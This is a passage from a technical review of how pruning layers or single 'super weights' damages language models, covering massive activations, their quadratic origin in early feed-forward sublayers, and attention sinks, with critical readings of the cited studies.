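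He and colleagues attribute the gap between ranking and writing partly to softmax. They found that removing a sublayer outside the first and last layers barely changes the direction of the stream or the relative scores of the tokens. But softmax can turn small differences in those scores into large shifts in probability, which do much less harm when the model only has to rank a few options than when it writes.

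Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, traced this on individual questions after removing half of the weights from throughout Qwen3-8B. Asked when the Azores were discovered, the intact model wrote "Around 1427". The pruned model wrote "the 15th century", which is true but too vague to count as correct, though it still picked the right date from a list. When a pruned model could pick the right answer but no longer write it, the answer's first token had typically fallen to third or fourth among the model's most likely next tokens. Accuracy fell from 46.9% to 37.8% when the model always wrote its most likely token. But the chance of finding the right answer among ten random samples hardly changed (57.0% before, 56.3% after), so the pruned model could evidently still produce most of the lost answers.

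Scoring the wrong tokens can mislead even when the model writes out its reasoning. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, ranked attention heads by how much removing each one raised the loss on GSM8K solutions. Scoring only the final answer gave almost no signal, because the chain of thought had already stated the answer and the model only had to copy it. In two models with 1.5 billion parameters, pruning by the answer-only ranking left accuracy 27.6 and 32.2 points lower than pruning by the loss on the reasoning itself.

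### How small errors multiply

A layer could also look essential to reasoning even if removing it makes each step only slightly worse. Suppose a solution has n steps that must all be right, and each step independently goes wrong with probability e. The chance of a correct answer is (1 − e)ⁿ. With 30 steps and a 2% error rate per step, this is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%.

| Error rate per step | 1 step | 5 steps | 30 steps |
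|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 97.0% |
| 0.5% | 99.5% | 97.5% | 86.0% |
| 2% | 98.0% | 90.4% | 54.5% |
| 5% | 95.0% | 77.4% | 21.5% |

If removing a layer raised the error rate per step from 0.1% to 2%, accuracy on one-step questions would drop by about 2 points, which is easy to miss. On 30-step problems, it would drop by more than 42 points. The layer would seem to specialize in reasoning, although the damage to each step was small and general.

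Real errors are less regular than the formula assumes. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that long answers are more reliable than the formula predicts, because a few key tokens carry most of the risk and models often correct themselves as they write. But *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy on its repetitive tasks could fall faster than the formula predicts, because the error rate grew with output length.

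Even so, the formula gives a rough idea of whether compounding could explain the results on GSM8K, whose problems usually take only a few steps. The intact Qwen model scores 89.4% in Shrestha and colleagues' tests, which corresponds to an error rate of about 2% per step if each problem takes five steps. Losing 70% of that score, in the middle of the range that Nepal and colleagues report, would leave about 27% and imply an error rate of about 23% per step. Compounding makes the drop look bigger, but the individual steps must also have become much less reliable.

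Shrestha and colleagues tested this more directly with 200 sums such as (7 + 5) − 6, whose single-digit answers require the model to produce only one token. Removing layers near the middle of Llama lowered accuracy substantially, and the layers that mattered were largely the same ones whose removal lowered accuracy on GSM8K. The model writes no intermediate steps in which errors could accumulate, so at least part of the damage is to arithmetic itself.

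An earlier experiment by Gromov and colleagues supports the same conclusion, though less firmly. They tested whether the deeper layers of Llama 2 70B matter for reasoning specifically or for any answer that takes many tokens to write. GSM8K scores fell as soon as they removed any layers, whereas MMLU scores at first held steady, even when the model wrote a chain of thought before answering. But writing a chain of thought had already lowered the intact model's MMLU score from about 69% to about 43%, so the answers may not have depended much on the content of that chain. HellaSwag scores also fell at once, although that benchmark involves no writing. This is hard to reconcile with Song and colleagues' finding that removing a single middle or late layer barely affects HellaSwag scores, although their model was smaller and Gromov and colleagues removed blocks of layers.

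### Does the reasoning happen in these layers?

"Arithmetic" describes the observed loss better than "reasoning", because in the example about Joy's book, the damaged Qwen model still chose the right operations and applied them in the right order. But Shrestha and colleagues found that removing layer 23 from Qwen also caused many more mismatched brackets in the code it wrote. One layer may do several jobs, or removing it may disturb later layers that do them.

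Nepal and colleagues looked for an explanation in how each layer groups tokens. They clustered the tokens of a long prompt by their vectors and compared the clusters at each layer with those at layer 0. The similarity dropped around the critical layers for mathematics problems but hardly changed for trivia. They suggest that solving a problem requires mixing different kinds of tokens, such as numbers and operators. But they used only one prompt per subject and present the analysis as exploratory. The results also don't show that a large change in the clusters produces the correct answer.

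Mishra tried to separate importance for reasoning from general importance and could not do so reliably. The importance specific to reasoning was no larger than the measurement noise. During pruning, protecting the components that scored highest on reasoning-specific importance worked worse than protecting those that mattered in general. The models were small, and the test covered components smaller than whole layers, but the result casts doubt on the idea of a separate set of reasoning components.

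Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) report the clearest contrary result in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*. They removed one layer at a time from s1.1-7B, a reasoning model built on the instruction-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B, and tested it on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. Removing almost any layer lowered the score, often substantially. They conclude that reasoning is spread widely through the network.

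Compounding errors could reconcile this with the few critical layers that Nepal and colleagues found in closely related models. Solutions to AIME problems can run to thousands of tokens, so damage too slight to show up on GSM8K could derail them. AIME has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so some of the smaller differences between layers could be noise.

These long solutions also lost fluency. Removing one layer by ShortGPT's criterion caused 83% of s1.1-7B's responses to get stuck repeating the same text, up from 30%. Fine-tuning eliminated the loops but did not restore the model's ability to benefit from longer reasoning.

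Retraining gives some evidence of whether the remaining layers can take over. Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of Llama's layers, which reduced its GSM8K score to 0.9%, and then fine-tuned it on the intact model's solutions to GSM8K training problems. The score rose to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% for the intact model. Llama's remaining layers could thus support much of the lost ability, but Mistral recovered only to 11.3%, compared with 46.1% when intact.

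Song and colleagues tested this by copying the attention output matrix from one layer of a distilled Llama into the same layer of the ordinary model. If that matrix in a single layer held the distilled model's advantage in reasoning, one swap should have transferred much of it. The swaps produced only slight gains, mostly in the middle layers, and the reverse swaps lowered the distilled model's score by at most about 6 points.

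## Super weights: how single critical numbers are found and what their removal does

Skipping one layer of Llama-7B removes about 200 million weights, so we can't tell from the result whether the damage comes from all of them or only a few. Testing the model's seven billion weights one by one would take more than 200 years at one second per test. In a paper posted in November 2024 and revised in July 2025, Yu and colleagues described a shortcut that needs only a few runs of the model.

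Yu and colleagues started from massive activations, which *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had measured in many models. In Llama 2 7B, the largest activation is about 2,600, while the median is 0.2. The massive activations appear abruptly in the output of a single early layer. A layer that produces such large values in one step must contain something unusual, so Yu and colleagues looked for it in the weights.

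### Tracing a spike to one weight

Their search concerns the down-projection and has five steps:

1. Run the model on one short prompt and record the values that enter and leave the down-projection in every layer.
2. For each layer, plot the input value with the largest magnitude. Do the same for the output.
3. Find the layer where both plots spike. In Llama-7B this is layer 2.
4. Note which unit holds the input spike (7003) and which channel holds the output spike (3968). The candidate is the weight that connects them, in row 3968 and column 7003 of the matrix.
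5. Set that weight to zero and run the prompt again. If large spikes remain, go back to step 2.

The caption of the published plot swaps the words "row" and "column", but the coordinates [3968, 7003] put the channel first. According to *Language models are getting harder to kill* (Wesel, 2025), the code released with the paper flags a layer when both its input and its output contain a value above 50.

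The method relies on how matrix multiplication adds things up. Let X_ik be the value of unit k at token i, and let W_jk be the weight that connects unit k to channel j. The amount that the sublayer writes into channel j at token i is then

Y_ij = X_i1 W_j1 + X_i2 W_j2 + … + X_iH W_jH

where H is the number of units, which is 11,008 in Llama-7B. If one unit's value and its weight are both far larger than the others, their product swamps the rest of the sum:

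Y_ij ≈ X_ik W_jk

The output spike therefore gives j, the input spike gives k, and together they point to a single weight.

An invented example shows how one term can outweigh eleven thousand others. Suppose one unit has a value of 500 and a weight of 2, while each of the other 11,007 units has a value of 0.1 and a weight of 0.02. The large term is 1,000. The others are 0.002 each and add up to about 22, even if none cancel out. Both the value and the weight have to be large. With an ordinary weight, the large unit would contribute 10, and with an ordinary value, the large weight would contribute 0.2. A list of a model's largest weights is therefore a poor guide to its super weights.

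To check that the weight causes the massive activation, Yu and colleagues zeroed it, and the activation shrank by 75%. The remaining quarter must come from other terms in the sum or from other layers, so the approximation is good but not exact.

A pair of spikes only identifies a candidate, which is then tested by zeroing the weight. Wesel applied the search to mixture-of-experts models and found that some spikes appeared with the demonstration prompt but disappeared from the average over 100 varied prompts. In most of those models, zeroing the candidates left the text coherent. The spikes are more dependable in at least one dense model, OLMo-1B. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) reports that the same nine positions spiked in each of 1,000 Wikipedia passages.

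### The published directory

Yu and colleagues published the coordinates of 21 super weights in nine models, including models from OLMo, an open family from the Allen Institute for AI, and Phi-3 mini, a small model from Microsoft. Anyone who downloads one of the nine can repeat the removal experiment with a single line of code.

| Model | Super weights | Layer | Channel (row) | Unit (column) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
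| Llama 7B | 1 | 2 | 3968 | 7003 |
| Llama 13B | 2 | 2 | 2231 | 2278, 6939 |
| Llama 30B | 3 | 3, 3, 10 | 5633 | 12817, 17439, 14386 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1 | 1 | 2533 | 7890 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1 | 3 | 4743 | 7678 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 1 | 2070 | 7310 |
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 1 | 1764 | 1710, 8041 |
| OLMo-7B | 4 | 1, 2, 7, 24 | 269 | 7467, 8275, 453, 2300 |
| Phi-3 mini | 6 | 2, 4 | 525, 1113, 1693 | 808 (layer 2), 2723 (layer 4) |

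In eight of the nine models, all the super weights write to the same channel, even when they sit in different layers. The exception is Phi-3 mini, where one unit in layer 2 and another in layer 4 each write to the same three channels.

Eighteen of the 21 weights are in layers 1 to 4. The other three are in layer 10 of Llama 30B and layers 7 and 24 of OLMo-7B. Yu and colleagues write in their introduction that super weights are always in an early layer, but layer 24 is three quarters of the way through OLMo-7B's 32 layers. Apple, where most of the team worked, more accurately says "typically" in its own summary of the research. A weight in layer 24 can't be the one that first creates the massive activation. It might reinforce the activation or help cancel it, but the directory lists only positions, not values, so it isn't clear which.

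When a model has several super weights, the search finds the second only after zeroing the first, so being listed in the directory doesn't prove that removing that weight alone would ruin the model. The directory also doesn't account for every massive activation. Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations in two channels of Llama 2 7B (1415 and 2533) and two channels of Llama 2 13B (2100 and 4743), but the directory lists a weight for only one channel in each model.

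### Removing one weight and removing 7,000

The main experiment compares three versions of Llama-7B: the intact model, one without its super weight, and one that keeps the super weight but loses 7,000 of its other largest weights, some of them larger than the super weight. SciQ, in the table below, is another set of science questions, and C4 is a collection of web pages.

| Test | Intact | Without the super weight | Without 7,000 other large weights |
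|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 41.81% | 19.80% | 41.47% |
| ARC-Easy | 75.29% | 39.60% | 74.83% |
| HellaSwag | 56.93% | 30.68% | 56.35% |
| LAMBADA | 73.51% | 0.52% | 69.88% |
| PIQA | 78.67% | 59.90% | 78.51% |
| SciQ | 94.60% | 39.40% | 94.40% |
| WinoGrande | 70.01% | 56.12% | 69.14% |
| Average accuracy | 70.11% | 35.14% | 69.22% |
| Perplexity, Wikipedia text | 5.67 | 1,211.11 | 6.08 |
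| Perplexity, C4 | 7.08 | 763.65 | 7.57 |

Removing the one weight lowers average accuracy by 35 points, while removing the 7,000 lowers it by less than one point. Given the prompt "My favorite condiment is", the intact model continues with "mustard" and a remark about the taste, but without the super weight it produces a string of punctuation marks with a few Greek letters and a Chinese character.

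In their abstract, Yu and colleagues describe the rise in perplexity as "3 orders of magnitude", or a factor of 1,000. Llama-7B's perplexity actually rose by a factor of about 214 on Wikipedia text, from 5.67 to 1,211.11, and by about 108 on C4. Yu and colleagues may have been thinking of the step from single digits to thousands. Subramanian and colleagues measured larger increases in the two OLMo models, by factors of 3,663 and 4,400. The introduction to Yu and colleagues' paper also overstates the loss of accuracy, describing it as a fall to practically zero, which happened only on LAMBADA.

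The comparison with 7,000 other weights shows that being very large does not by itself make a weight indispensable. Subramanian and colleagues reached the same conclusion in five further models, where removing weights chosen only for their size had no measurable effect. A stricter control would be to zero other weights in column 7003 of the same matrix. Those weights multiply the same enormous activation, so the test would separate the importance of the weight from the importance of the unit.

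Losing the massive activation explains only part of the damage from removing the weight. When Yu and colleagues removed the weight but restored the activation by hand, the model recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. "How one weight reaches every later layer" discusses this result.

### Why common words become more likely

Yu and colleagues also averaged the damaged model's next-token probabilities over 500 LAMBADA passages. Stopwords, the very common words and punctuation marks that carry little meaning, had become more likely. In Llama-7B, the probability of "the" roughly doubled, that of a full stop rose about fivefold, and that of a comma about tenfold. Many other words became two to three times less likely. OLMo-7B and Mistral 7B changed in much the same way.

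For example, given the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model assigns "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, the most likely next word is "the", at 9.0%.

Yu and colleagues conclude that super weights suppress stopwords, and they describe the damaged model as shifting almost all of its probability to stopwords. The second claim goes too far for this example. If the most likely token has a probability of only 9%, the total is spread over at least a dozen tokens and probably many more, so the model's predictions have become less certain as well as biased toward stopwords.

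The first claim can also be read another way. A model that can no longer use the context would do best to guess common words, because they are usually what comes next. On this reading, the super weight has no particular connection with stopwords, and they become more likely because everything that would normally favour a more specific word has stopped working.

*Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for this. It studies channels that, unlike massive activations, take extreme values in the last layer for at least half of all inputs. Llama 3 8B has 12 such channels. When Macocco and colleagues zeroed all the other channels in that layer, the model nearly always predicted "in", "and", a comma or an opening bracket. When they zeroed the 12 instead, accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 49.2% to 41.8%,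 and the number of different tokens the model predicted rose from 8,034 to 12,030.

Several models have a built-in push towards common words, which the other channels have to outweigh whenever a rarer word is right. If removing the super weight scrambles those channels but leaves the push intact, stopwords will become more likely even if nothing had been suppressing them directly. Nobody seems to have tested this. One test would be to damage a model equally badly by an unrelated method and see whether the probability of stopwords rises by the same amount. Yu and colleagues compared the model without its super weight only with the intact model.

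### Making the weight larger

If removing a super weight is so harmful, enlarging it might help. Yu and colleagues multiplied super weights by factors between 0 and 3 and measured average accuracy on the same seven tests. The best factor raised the average by 0.39 points in Llama 7B, 0.10 in Llama 13B, 0.06 in Llama 30B and 0.04 in Mistral 7B.

They call these gains tiny but consistent, and find it surprising that changing one number out of billions helps at all. But they chose each factor because it gave the highest average on these same tests, and the original size was one of the options, so the result could hardly have been a loss. The largest gain on a single test, 1.1 points for Llama-7B on WinoGrande, is 14 questions out of 1,267.

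The better evidence is that LAMBADA and WinoGrande scores rose in all four models. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, scores on a given test would rise in all four models one time in 16, and this would happen on at least two of the seven tests about 7% of the time. Choosing the factors for their high averages makes such a pattern even more likely. The gains could be real, but a fair test would choose the factor on one set of questions and measure the effect on another.

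The exact size of the weight matters surprisingly little. In the plot for Llama-7B, accuracy changes by only about a point between half and three times the original size. Normalization is a likely reason. In the earlier toy stream (1000, 1, 1, 1), tripling the large value leaves it at about 2 after normalization and only shrinks the others from 0.002 to 0.0007. The next sublayer receives almost the same vector, because the large channel already accounts for nearly all of the vector's length. The other channels return to full size only when the large value disappears.

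### Earlier work on very small regions

Others had already broken models by changing very few numbers. Besides the 48-number result described earlier, Kovaleva and colleagues found in 2021 that zeroing 24 numbers in one RoBERTa channel raised the loss from 1.99 to 5.23, a 26-fold rise in perplexity.

The first case of a single number ruining a large modern model appears to be in *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), published a year before the super weight paper. Llama's normalization step multiplies each channel by a learned scale. In Llama 2 13B, Zhao and colleagues took the scale for channel 2100 at the start of layer 1 and reset it to 1, its value before training. Perplexity on Chinese text rose from 5.865 to 83,224. The same change in layer 0, or to either of two randomly chosen channels in layer 1, had practically no effect.

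Multiplying one channel's learned scale by 4 raised perplexity to 258, and the model continued "Fudan University is located in" with strings such as "tet tet at tete". Multiplying the scale by 10 raised perplexity to 4,363. Resetting it to 1 did even more damage, which suggests that the learned scale was well below 0.1 and that the reset enlarged it too. The model probably failed because the channel reached the attention sublayer at many times its usual size, rather than because something was missing, as when a super weight is removed.

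Zhao and colleagues came across this number while looking for a "core region" of about 1% of the weights that supports language in general. They trained Llama 2 further on six languages and picked out the weights that had changed least relative to their size.

Much the same team used a different criterion in a follow-up. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models*, defined a weight's importance as the change in loss when it is set to zero. Measuring this directly would take one test per weight, so they estimated it as

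importance of weight j ≈ |g_j θ_j|

where θ_j is the weight and g_j is the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. Training computes the gradients of all the weights together, so the estimate is cheap. It assumes that the loss continues to change at the same rate all the way to zero, however, and that is least reliable for a weight whose removal transforms the whole model. The method of Yu and colleagues avoids the problem because it uses no gradients.

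Removing the top 3% of weights by this measure raised the perplexity of Llama 2 7B on Arabic from 6.8 to about 127,000. Removing a random 3% raised it only to 7.9. A version that had lost the top 1% recovered after training on 2,000 Chinese samples when the removed weights were free to change. Its perplexity returned to about 6 on Chinese and 14 on English, close to the original levels. When Zhang, Zhao and colleagues held the removed weights at zero, the model needed 200,000 samples to recover its Chinese, and its English perplexity was still above 5,000.

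They then tested single channels by removing the corresponding rows or columns from the attention and feed-forward matrices in every layer. Removing the most important channel raised the 13B model's perplexity from about 5.9 to 5,218. When they kept channels 2100 and 4743 and removed the most important of the others, perplexity rose only to 11.1. But removing the ten most important of the others still pushed it above 500,000, so the model needs more than those two channels.

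Channel 4743 is also where the super weight of Llama 2 13B writes, and both channels hold massive activations. Channel 2533 in the 7B model also appears in all three studies. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues found these channels from gradients in six languages, Sun, Chen and colleagues by measuring the residual stream, and Yu and colleagues by tracing spikes through the down-projection. Three such different methods would be unlikely to agree on one channel out of 4,096 in the 7B model, and one out of 5,120 in the 13B model, unless those channels were exceptional.

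Sun, Chen and colleagues had also shown that zeroing the activations is enough to break a model. Zeroing two values where they first appear in Llama 2 13B raised its perplexity from 4.88 to 5,729, although setting them to their averages did no harm. They had not identified which weights produced those values.

The closest parallel to the super weight appeared a few weeks earlier. In *House of Cards*, Oh, Shin and Oh (2024) gave Llama 3 models only the start-of-text token and found the five units with the largest values in the layer where massive activations begin. They then zeroed the rows of the gate and up matrices that feed those units. In the equation above, this removes the large X_ik, whereas Yu and colleagues removed the large W_jk. It changes more weights, 40,960 in the 8B model, but still only 0.0005% of the total. Average accuracy on five tests fell from 73.0% to 39.4% in the 8B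 model and from 81.3% to 38.1% in the 405B model.

The layers involved are layer 1 in Llama 3 8B and layer 3 in Llama 3 70B, counting from 0. Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi found the later cornerstones of these models, FFN 1 and FFN 3, in the same layers. Their accounts of Mixtral conflict over whether the cornerstone is MoE 1 or MoE 3. The method gives layer 1 for Mixtral, which supports MoE 1.

Oh and colleagues also tried the reverse, keeping the five units and zeroing all the other rows of the two matrices. The 8B model still scored 71.0%, and its perplexity rose only from 5.75 to 10.15. Most of what makes FFN 1 a cornerstone therefore lies in five of its 14,336 units. The 70B model depends on more units: its score fell from 80.1% to 59.4% with five, and it needed about 30 to stay near its original level.

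## How one weight reaches every later layer

Llama-7B's super weight affects one channel of one early sublayer's output, so removing it changes a single number in each token's vector at that point. For most tokens, that number was unremarkable. But at one or a few tokens, the weight creates a massive activation that later attention sublayers depend on, so the damage spreads to every later layer and every later token.

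### Massive activations work like constants

Sun, Chen and colleagues count a value in the residual stream as a massive activation if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. Among the roughly 40,000 values for a short text, Llama 2 7B has at most four massive activations, with magnitudes of 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. They lie in two channels, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Llama 2 13B has them only at the first token. Mistral 7B and Mixtral also have them at other punctuation marks and at words with little meaning, such as "and" and "of".

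Massive activations are different from the outlier channels that Dettmers and colleagues described. By that definition, Llama 2 7B has 10 outlier channels and Llama 2 13B has 25, and Sun, Chen and colleagues found no massive activations in any of them.

Massive activations hardly depend on the text. Across 100 long passages, the largest one in Llama 2 13B had an average magnitude of 1,278 and a standard deviation of 15, or about 1%. The largest in the 7B model averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. To test whether this small variation matters, Sun, Chen and colleagues changed the massive activations only in the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the model run as usual. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy over five tasks.

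| Massive activations | Llama 2 7B: perplexity | Llama 2 7B: accuracy | Llama 2 13B: perplexity | Llama 2 13B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their averages | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing the same number of ordinary-sized values did no harm. So the model needs these few large values, but it works just as well if they are the same for every text. Sun, Chen and colleagues compare them to bias terms, the constants that many neural networks add to a sublayer's output. In Li and Janson's terms, the collapse is almost pure spoofing, because zeroing the large values deletes no information about the text but gives later layers a stream unlike any they received in training.

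### How a feed-forward sublayer produces them

Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced the massive activations to their origin in Llama and Qwen models. They call each sublayer a block and number the blocks from 1, so attention blocks are odd and feed-forward blocks are even. In most of the models, a single early feed-forward block, which they call a step-up block, writes the massive activations into the stream in one step. If layers are numbered from 0, an even block b is the feed-forward sublayer of layer b/2 − 1, so block 4, the step-up block of Llama 2 7B, is in layer 1.

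Their explanation starts from the feed-forward formula. Let h be the normalized vector of a token, and let g_i and u_i be the rows of the gate and up matrices that belong to unit i. The unit's value is SiLU(g_i·h) × (u_i·h). For tokens that are about to receive a massive activation, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that SiLU leaves the gate values almost unchanged, so we can drop it. If w_ki is the down-projection weight from unit i to channel k, the sublayer's output in that channel is

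y_k ≈ Σ_i w_ki (g_i·h)(u_i·h)

The vector h appears twice in every term, so this is a quadratic form, the many-variable version of ax²:

y_k ≈ hᵀ U_k h, where U_k = Σ_i w_ki g_i u_iᵀ

Averaging U_k with its transpose gives a symmetric matrix S_k without changing the result. A symmetric matrix splits into perpendicular directions s₁, s₂ and so on, each of length 1 and each with its own eigenvalue λ, which turns the output into a weighted sum of squares:

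y_k ≈ λ₁(s₁·h)² + λ₂(s₂·h)² + …

For an ordinary channel, no eigenvalue stands out. For a channel with massive activations, one eigenvalue is orders of magnitude larger than the rest, and only its term matters:

y_k ≈ λ(s·h)²

Normalization gives h a length of √d, where d is the number of channels. (The learned scales don't disturb this, because Sun, Canziani and colleagues fold them into the next weight matrix.) The dot product s·h is therefore √d cos θ, where θ is the angle between the token's vector and the direction s, and

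y_k ≈ λ d cos² θ

The last step in the paper is λ√d cos θ, which appears to be a misprint, since squaring √d cos θ gives d cos² θ.

Llama 2 7B has 4,096 channels. For a vector pointing in a random direction, cos² θ averages 1/4,096, so the output is about λ. When cos θ is 0.5, the output is 1,024λ. The same weights can produce an output a thousand times larger for one token than for another just because the tokens' vectors point in different directions. Sun, Canziani and colleagues call s the spike direction, and token vectors that align with it trigger the large output.

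The super weight is one factor in λ. In the channels concerned, certain units have unusually large down-projection weights, and each unit's gate and up rows point in nearly the same direction. If one such unit's rows are exactly a·s and b·s, where a and b are their lengths, the unit contributes w_ki × ab × (s·h)² to the channel. If this contribution outweighs those of all the other units, λ is approximately w_ki × ab, and setting w_ki to zero removes the dominant eigenvalue. This explains the pair of spikes that Yu and colleagues use for their search. The input spike is ab(s·h)², and the super weight multiplies it to produce the output spike.

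All the channels with massive activations in a model have nearly the same trigger direction, so they spike together and in almost fixed proportions. One unit that writes to several channels, as in Phi-3 mini, would produce this pattern. The four magnitudes in Llama 2 7B also fit it, if the two largest belong to one token and the other two to another. The smaller value is then 59% of the larger in the first pair and 60% in the second, although the values in the first pair are more than three times as large.

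Very few units seem to do this. When Oh and colleagues kept only one unit in this sublayer instead of five, Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters still performed nearly as well as the intact models.

In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the normalization step before the step-up block in Qwen3-4B. The first token's vector has its largest values in channels with large learned scales, so after normalization it is much longer than other tokens' vectors. Removing this step made the massive activation much smaller but did not eliminate it. When they removed the feed-forward sublayer instead, large values still emerged in the middle layers and then faded. So the step-up block is the main source of the massive activation in that model, but other sublayers can write large values too.

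### Why the first token sets it off

Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested each token in the vocabulary at the start of a text. Depending on the model, 98.4% to 99.9% of tokens received a massive activation there, though the same tokens rarely do at later positions. The exceptions were mostly rare characters from scripts with little training data. Their embeddings had barely changed from their random starting values.

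The cause is the attention sublayer. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so in every head it gives itself a weight of exactly one. The head's output is then just the token's own value vector, and the whole sublayer reduces to multiplication by one fixed matrix:

attention output = W × h

At the first position, the same matrix always applies, and in the trained models it turns nearly every token's vector towards the trigger direction. The output at later positions also mixes in value vectors from other tokens, in proportions that change with the text.

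The vector for a full stop or line break turns towards the trigger for a different reason. Its embedding points in nearly the same direction as the learned scales of the early normalization steps, so normalization makes it unusually large. Many heads then give most of their attention to the token itself, regardless of what came before. This is similar enough to the first token's isolation that the same fixed matrices turn its vector towards the trigger.

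Being first in the text isn't always enough to give a token massive activations. When Oh and colleagues gave Mistral 7B a text without the special start-of-text token, the massive activations appeared at the first full stop rather than the first word. Adding the start-of-text token at the front moved them to that token. Putting it after the full stop produced massive activations at both tokens.

The first token's isolation also helps explain why replacing massive activations with their averages does no harm. Later tokens cannot influence the first token, so its vector contains nothing about the rest of the text at any layer. If every text begins with the same start-of-text token, that vector is the same every time. Sun, Canziani and colleagues therefore describe massive activations as implicit parameters, which the model recomputes from its weights on every run.

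### Persistence and cancellation

The massive activation persists after the step-up block because sublayers only add to the stream. The middle blocks usually add values to the affected channels that are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the massive activation. If the activation is 2,600, a typical contribution is about 3 to 26.

Near the end of the model, one or more step-down blocks add a value of about the same size and the opposite sign, which brings the channel back to normal. Sun, Canziani and colleagues list these blocks for seven models, and all of them lie in the last four layers. In Llama 2 7B, the step-down block is the feed-forward sublayer of layer 30, and in Llama 3 8B it is the last sublayer. OLMo-7B's super weight is in layer 24 of 32, well before the last four, so it is more likely to reinforce the massive activation than to cancel it, although OLMo was not among the seven models.

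The step-down blocks in Llama 2 7B use the same quadratic mechanism as the step-up block, but losing one should matter far less. If the last sublayer fails to cancel a massive activation, the error spoils predictions only at the few tokens with massive activations, because no later layer can spread it to other tokens. This may partly explain why Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi found no cornerstone at the end of Llama 3 8B.

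### From a large value to an attention sink

Normalization changes a massive activation before attention carries it to other tokens. It limits the magnitude of any channel to √d, which is 64 for a model with 4,096 channels. More importantly, it makes the tokens that have massive activations nearly identical to each other.

This example assumes that, of the four magnitudes in Llama 2 7B, 2,622 and 1,547 are the values at the first token, and 802 and 477 are those at the full stop. The other channels are so small that they hardly affect the length of either token's vector.

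| Token | Values in the stream | Length | After normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 2,622 and 1,547 | 3,044 | 55.1 and 32.5 |
| Full stop | 802 and 477 | 933 | 55.0 and 32.7 |

A typical value of 0.2 in another channel of the first token becomes 0.004. The next sublayer therefore receives almost the same vector for both tokens, with two large entries and thousands close to zero. Sun, Canziani and colleagues confirmed this by showing that such vectors pointed in different directions before the step-up block but had a cosine similarity close to 1 after it.

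Each attention head multiplies the normalized vector by its key matrix. Because the vector has only two large entries, the key is a combination of two rows of that matrix, always in the same proportions. Every head therefore has one fixed key for these tokens, regardless of the text. In many heads, training has placed the queries of ordinary tokens closer to this fixed key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens, so an attention sink forms. In the remaining heads, the queries are about as close to the other keys as to the fixed one, and no sink forms.

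A modest difference in scores is enough to give the sink most of the attention. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that scores in Llama 2 7B tend to be negative between ordinary tokens and are slightly positive for tokens with massive activations. Suppose the sink scores 1 and a hundred other tokens score −5 each. Softmax exponentiates the scores, giving e¹ = 2.72 for the sink and a total of 100 × e⁻⁵ = 0.67 for the other tokens, so the sink receives 80% of the attention. If the sink's score also fell to −5, it would receive about 1%, and the head would spread its attention over the whole text.

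The head also passes on a nearly constant value vector, because that vector comes from the same normalized input as the key. In the sentence "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", the tokens "Summer" and the first full stop receive most of the attention. Sun, Chen and colleagues separated these two tokens' contribution to the attention output from that of all the other tokens. The two tokens' contribution was nearly identical at every position in the sentence and very similar for other sentences. A head with a sink therefore mostly adds a constant to the stream, plus a small amount of information from the text.

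A weight that matters mainly at one or two tokens can affect all the others through attention. When the massive activation disappears, the first token's other channels return to their ordinary size, which changes its key and value vectors. Attention heads in every later layer then add a different output at every token that attends to the first token.

Shi, Wang and colleagues report two findings that fit this account. First, attention sinks begin in the layer right after the massive activation appears. Second, in a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, erasing the largest channels from the massive-activation token's vector lowered accuracy from 80.3% to 49.2% on PIQA and from 86.7% to 29.1% on ARC-Challenge, both close to chance. Erasing random channels lowered the scores to 56.0% and 57.5%, presumably because the random choice sometimes included one of the large channels.

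However, massive activations and sinks are less closely linked than this chain suggests. Models trained with certain other normalization schemes have sinks without massive activations, as "Design choices that strengthen or prevent them" describes. That doesn't contradict the account for Llama, whose heads learned to use a key that depends on the massive activation. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (2026) challenges the account more directly by arguing that the two have separate functions. In its analysis, sinks keep ordinary tokens from mixing too much with one another, while massive activations keep the sink token's own content from mixing into other tokens.

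Removing the sink token's value vector brought the attention sinks back even while massive activations were completely suppressed. This should not have happened if sinks depended only on the fixed key that a massive activation creates. The result suggests that removing a massive activation does harm partly by letting the first token's content leak into all the others. It is still unknown how much of the collapse comes from this leak and how much comes from attention going to the wrong tokens.

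### Do the critical parts lie in the same places?

The super weight, the origin of the massive activation and the later feed-forward cornerstone should lie in the same sublayer if one mechanism underlies all these findings. The studies number their layers differently, so the table numbers every layer from 0. A dash means the study did not cover that model.

| Model | Massive activations begin | Super weight | Later cornerstone |
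|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | layer 1 (block 4) | layer 1 | – |
| Llama 2 13B | layer 3 (block 8) | layer 3 | – |
| Mistral 7B | layer 1 | layer 1 | – |
| Llama 3 8B | layer 1 | – | FFN 1 |
| Llama 3 70B | layer 3 | – | FFN 3 |
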